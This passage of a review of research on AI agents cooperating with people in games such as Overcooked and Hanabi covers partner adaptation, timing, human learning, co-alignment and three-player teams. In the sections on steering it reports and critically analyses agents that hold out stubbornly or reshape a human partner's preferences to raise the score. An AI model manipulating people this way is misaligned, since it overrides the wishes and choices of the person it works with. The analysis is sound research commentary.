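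In the conference paper's test with eight unfamiliar level 1 partners, the nested agent succeeded in 90% of episodes, compared with 57.5% for the best rival. The full version separates the effect of the training partners from the effect of the network design. The group's own network succeeded in 63% of episodes after training with level 0 cooks and 82% after training with level 1 cooks. Five networks from earlier methods also improved when trained with level 1 cooks, one from 35% to 92%. The choice of partners therefore matters more than the network. However, these tests favour nested training because the test partners came from the same procedure as the training partners.

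The agents' behaviour explains much of the difference. Level 1 cooks learn to wait, committing to a recipe after their level 0 partner 85.5% of the time. An agent trained only with level 0 cooks also learns to wait, so when it meets a level 1 cook, both may hesitate until time runs out. The level 2 agent commits first in about 80% of episodes, and its partner usually follows.

Leading works less well if the partner may be unable to follow. In a larger kitchen with six salads, each partner could make only two of them. The nested agent often picked up an ingredient and held it until it saw how its partner reacted. This agent succeeded in 77% of episodes, compared with at most 41% for the other trained agents. GPT-6.1, which chose among ready-made skills, succeeded in 89% of episodes in the first kitchen but only 33% in the larger one. It improved from 16% in the first episode with a partner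 to 46% in the fifth, so it learned about its partners, but slowly.

Twenty-five people then played with the nested agent and with PACE, a competing agent that had trained only with level 0 cooks. They delivered the right salad in 79.6% of episodes with the nested agent and 52.0% with PACE (p = 0.024). Success with the nested agent rose over the five episodes, while success with PACE stayed flat. People also rated the nested agent more adaptive. These results are encouraging, but we can't tell from the rise how much the agent adapted and how much the people did. PACE might also have done better with nested training, as it did in simulation.

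### The same agent at two speeds

Adapting to a partner takes time, and an agent that acts at every frame of the game may leave a person very little. In *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez tested one self-play policy in Overcooked at two speeds. In the first study, it acted at every frame. In the second, it paused between actions, with the pauses taken from games between people, and nothing else changed. After exclusions, 91 people played with the fast version and 85 with the slow one, for 20 episodes each. Sixty-two pairs of people were the comparison for both studies.

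The mixed pairs delivered fewer soups than either human pairs or AI pairs at both speeds. Roessling and colleagues divided the mixed pairs' score by that of the better unmixed group and got 0.13 at machine speed and 0.75 at human speed.

Slowing the AI down also lowers the score that mixed pairs are compared with, so this large apparent improvement doesn't necessarily mean that they perform better. Suppose mixed pairs deliver six soups at either speed, pairs of people deliver eight, and pairs of AIs deliver 46 at machine speed and eight at human speed. The ratio then rises from 6/46 = 0.13 to 6/8 = 0.75, although the mixed pairs still deliver six soups. Roessling and colleagues conclude that matching the speeds did not improve the team's overall performance.

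The division of labour did change. With the fast agent, people added more onions, and filled and delivered more dishes, than their partner did. With the slow agent, people concentrated on filling and delivering dishes while the agent concentrated on onions. A measure of how evenly the pairs shared the work rose from 1.27 to 1.39 (p < 0.001).

Surprisingly, the faster agent did less of the work. The likely reason is that it had trained with a partner as fast as itself, so a person who barely moved between the agent's actions put it in situations that hadn't come up in training. An agent trained with partners of many speeds might cope better, even at full speed. The published results are averages over all 20 episodes, so they don't show whether people gradually got used to either version.

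### Do people get better at working with an AI?

A 2024 analysis of 74 studies found that, on average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, went back to those studies and found that participants usually hadn't had a chance to learn. A typical study had one session of about 30 decisions, no practice, and no feedback on whether an answer was right. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development called the earlier conclusion overly pessimistic in an October 2026 press release, *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*.

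The reanalysis measures *synergy* as

g = (score together − score of the better one alone) / standard deviation

so g is positive only if the combination beats both the person and the AI. The estimates were:

| Studies | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 | 0.12 |
| Those in which the AI explained its advice | −0.31 | 0.30 |

Of these four figures, only −0.31 is clearly different from zero. An explanation may do harm if people have no way to find out when the AI's reasons are bad. But just ten of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none compared people who received it with people who didn't, so the studies with feedback may have had better results for some other reason.

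None of the ten used a cooperative game. In nine, people classified or predicted things, such as whether an X-rayed bag contained a weapon or who would win a basketball game, and in the tenth they translated computer code with an AI's help. In nearly all of the 370 comparisons in the full collection, the AI proposed answers and the person decided, so the AI made no moves of its own as a second player would.

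The finding therefore applies to Overcooked and Hanabi only by analogy. Players of these games usually get the feedback that most decision studies withheld, since they see each soup reach the counter and learn what a card was as soon as they play it. But although they can judge how the pair is doing from a shared score, they can't tell from it which partner is at fault. After losing a life in Hanabi, a player may not know whether she misread the hint or her partner gave a bad one.

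People may also adapt to an AI in ways that harm them. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran randomized trials with 1,222 people and gave some of them AI help with tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes of help, those participants did worse on their own and gave up more often than people who had never had it. The tasks weren't games either, but the results give more reason to worry about the cook who leaves every hard delivery to her agent.

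### When it pays to steer

Once a partner can change, an agent can raise the score by changing her. Suppose a pair earns 10 points per round if both cooks pass onions across the counter, 6 if both carry them round, and nothing if they do different things. The person carries. An agent that joins her earns 6n points over n rounds. An agent that insists on passing earns nothing for r rounds, until she gives in, and 10 per round after that. Insisting pays if

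10(n − r) > 6n, which means r < 0.4n

In a ten-round game, the agent gains by holding out if its human partner gives in within three rounds. In a 100-round game, it can hold out for 39 rounds and still gain. The shared reward alone is enough to make the agent stubborn once training includes partners who give in.

*Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) studied this kind of influence in Overcooked. The agent learned only from recordings of people playing with each other. The recordings contained no examples of successful influence, but the method could combine useful pieces of different games into a strategy for steering people towards better play. By also modelling the person's strategy, the agent could learn to change that strategy as well as the person's next action.

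Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, train an agent to steer without human recordings. They first build a pool of simulated teams, with a bonus for any action that makes a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely. A second network learns to recognize which of these teams the current play resembles. If p(m) is the degree of resemblance to team m and S(m) is that team's score on a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of the current play is

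Q = Σₘ p(m) · S(m)

The final agent earns points for soups plus a bonus whenever Q rises over the next few steps. Suppose the play so far looks 80% like a team that scores 0.4 and 20% like one that scores 0.9. Then Q is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.50. If the agent moves the game to an even mix of the two, Q rises to 0.65 and the agent earns a bonus proportional to the 0.15 increase.

Ten people each played in three kitchens with the steering agent and with two other agents. In a kitchen where onions must pass through a long chain of handovers, they averaged 251.4 points with the steering agent and 217.0 and 173.7 with the others. Both differences were significant, but the steering agent had no significant lead in the other two kitchens. The game waited for every player to choose an action before it moved on, so differences in speed could not affect the result.

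### When does steering override the person?

The steering agent looks for play that resembles high-scoring simulated teams. Sheng and Paleja acknowledge that these teams may not include the kinds of cooperation that people would prefer. For example, the person described earlier who carries onions round the kitchen might do so because she wants to practise moving through it. She might value a round of carrying at 6 and a round of passing at 4. An agent that holds out for three rounds of a ten-round game would then raise the score from 60 to 70, but reduce the game's value to her from 60 to 28, because she gets nothing for three rounds and 4 for each of the other seven.

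Steering counts as help when it leads the human to something she would choose if she knew all the options, and when she can refuse without losing much. The nested agent easily meets the first condition when it leads in the salad kitchen, since all three salads are worth the same and she only needs to know which one to make. It comes closer to meeting the second when it holds up an ingredient, watches her reaction and switches if she can't use it. The stubborn agent fails the second condition even when passing is better for her, because it works by making her plan worthless. The extreme case is the assistant that gains by keeping its human from acting at all.

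Many people don't know what they prefer until they try it. The cook may be glad afterwards that the agent made her pass onions. But if the agent has also changed her tastes, her approval is weak evidence that it was right to do so. An assistance game would stop the agent from sacrificing her wishes to score points, because her wishes determine its reward, but it still treats those wishes as fixed. If they can change during play, and the reward depends on what she wants at the end, the agent may gain by making her want things that are easy to provide.

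### Should people meet the machine halfway?

Li and Song (2025), in *Co-Alignment*, argue that alignment should run in both directions. In their view, standard training makes the AI conform to people and treats human thinking as fixed, although both could do better by learning from each other. They propose training the pair together with a limit on how far each may change. The penalty, which training keeps small, is

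λ_A · max(0, D(A ‖ A₀) − τ_A) + λ_H · max(0, D(H ‖ H₀) − τ_H)

A₀ and H₀ are the two players' original policies, and D is the KL divergence from them. Either player can change its policy up to the budget τ without penalty, and λ sets the penalty for going beyond it.

The test is a navigation game on an 8 × 8 grid. The AI moves but sees only nearby squares, while its partner sees the whole map and sends short messages. When both adapted, the pair reached the goal in 85.5% of games, compared with 70.3% when only the AI adapted. However, the paper also compares variants of the method, and the best variant succeeded in only 15.6% of games, so it is hard to know how large the benefit is.

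The "human" in this experiment was another neural network. Unlike a person, it could learn without effort and couldn't object. It also trained together with the AI, which is how two networks develop a code that only they understand. The experiment therefore shows that two programs can adapt to each other, but not whether a person could adapt to an AI or would want to.

The main objection to co-alignment is that it requires people to adapt to the machine. The designer sets the human's budget τ_H, but software can't penalize a person for changing too much, as it can a network. The budget also treats all change alike, so a cook who learns a better route may use as much of it as one who learns to jump out of the agent's way. Li and Song recognize part of the problem, and say that setting limits on an AI's influence over human thinking requires discussion beyond their technical bounds.

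One argument for the proposal is that people adapt whether or not anyone plans for it, and a method that ignores this fails to account for their effort. Hanabi players who learn the H-group conventions also adapt to their partners, but they can read the rules first, and they choose to learn them because other players will use them too. A person who learns one agent's habits may have to start again when the company replaces it. If adaptation is to be mutual, the person should at least be able to see what she is being asked to learn, and be free to decline it.

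### Two people and one AI

Nearly all of these experiments pair one person with one agent. Sheng and Paleja also formed ten teams of two people and an AI, in what they believe is the first Overcooked study of its kind. The agent then has to work with two people who are also adapting to each other.

Steering becomes harder in such a team. Suppose three players choose between X and Y, and the team earns 10 points for every pair of players that match. Two people use Y and the agent uses X, so the team earns 10. If the agent switches to Y, all three pairs match and the team immediately earns 30. If the agent persuades one person to switch to X, the score stays at 10, because the agent now matches that person but the two people no longer match each other. The score rises only once both people have switched.

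The teams played three kitchens with the steering agent and with the same two rival agents, and the players weren't allowed to talk. In a version of Forced Coordination for three cooks, teams averaged 479.1 points with the steering agent, compared with 435.1 and 423.0 with the others (p = 0.035 for both comparisons). The other two kitchens showed no significant advantage, even though one was the three-player version of the kitchen with the long chain of handovers, where the agent had done best with a single person. In simulations of that version, the trained agents also scored less than a simple hand-written strategy.

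With ten teams, the study could detect only fairly large differences. It measured the team's score, but not whether the agent changed how the two people worked together or whether they welcomed it. In the questionnaires, participants trusted their human teammate more than any of the machines.
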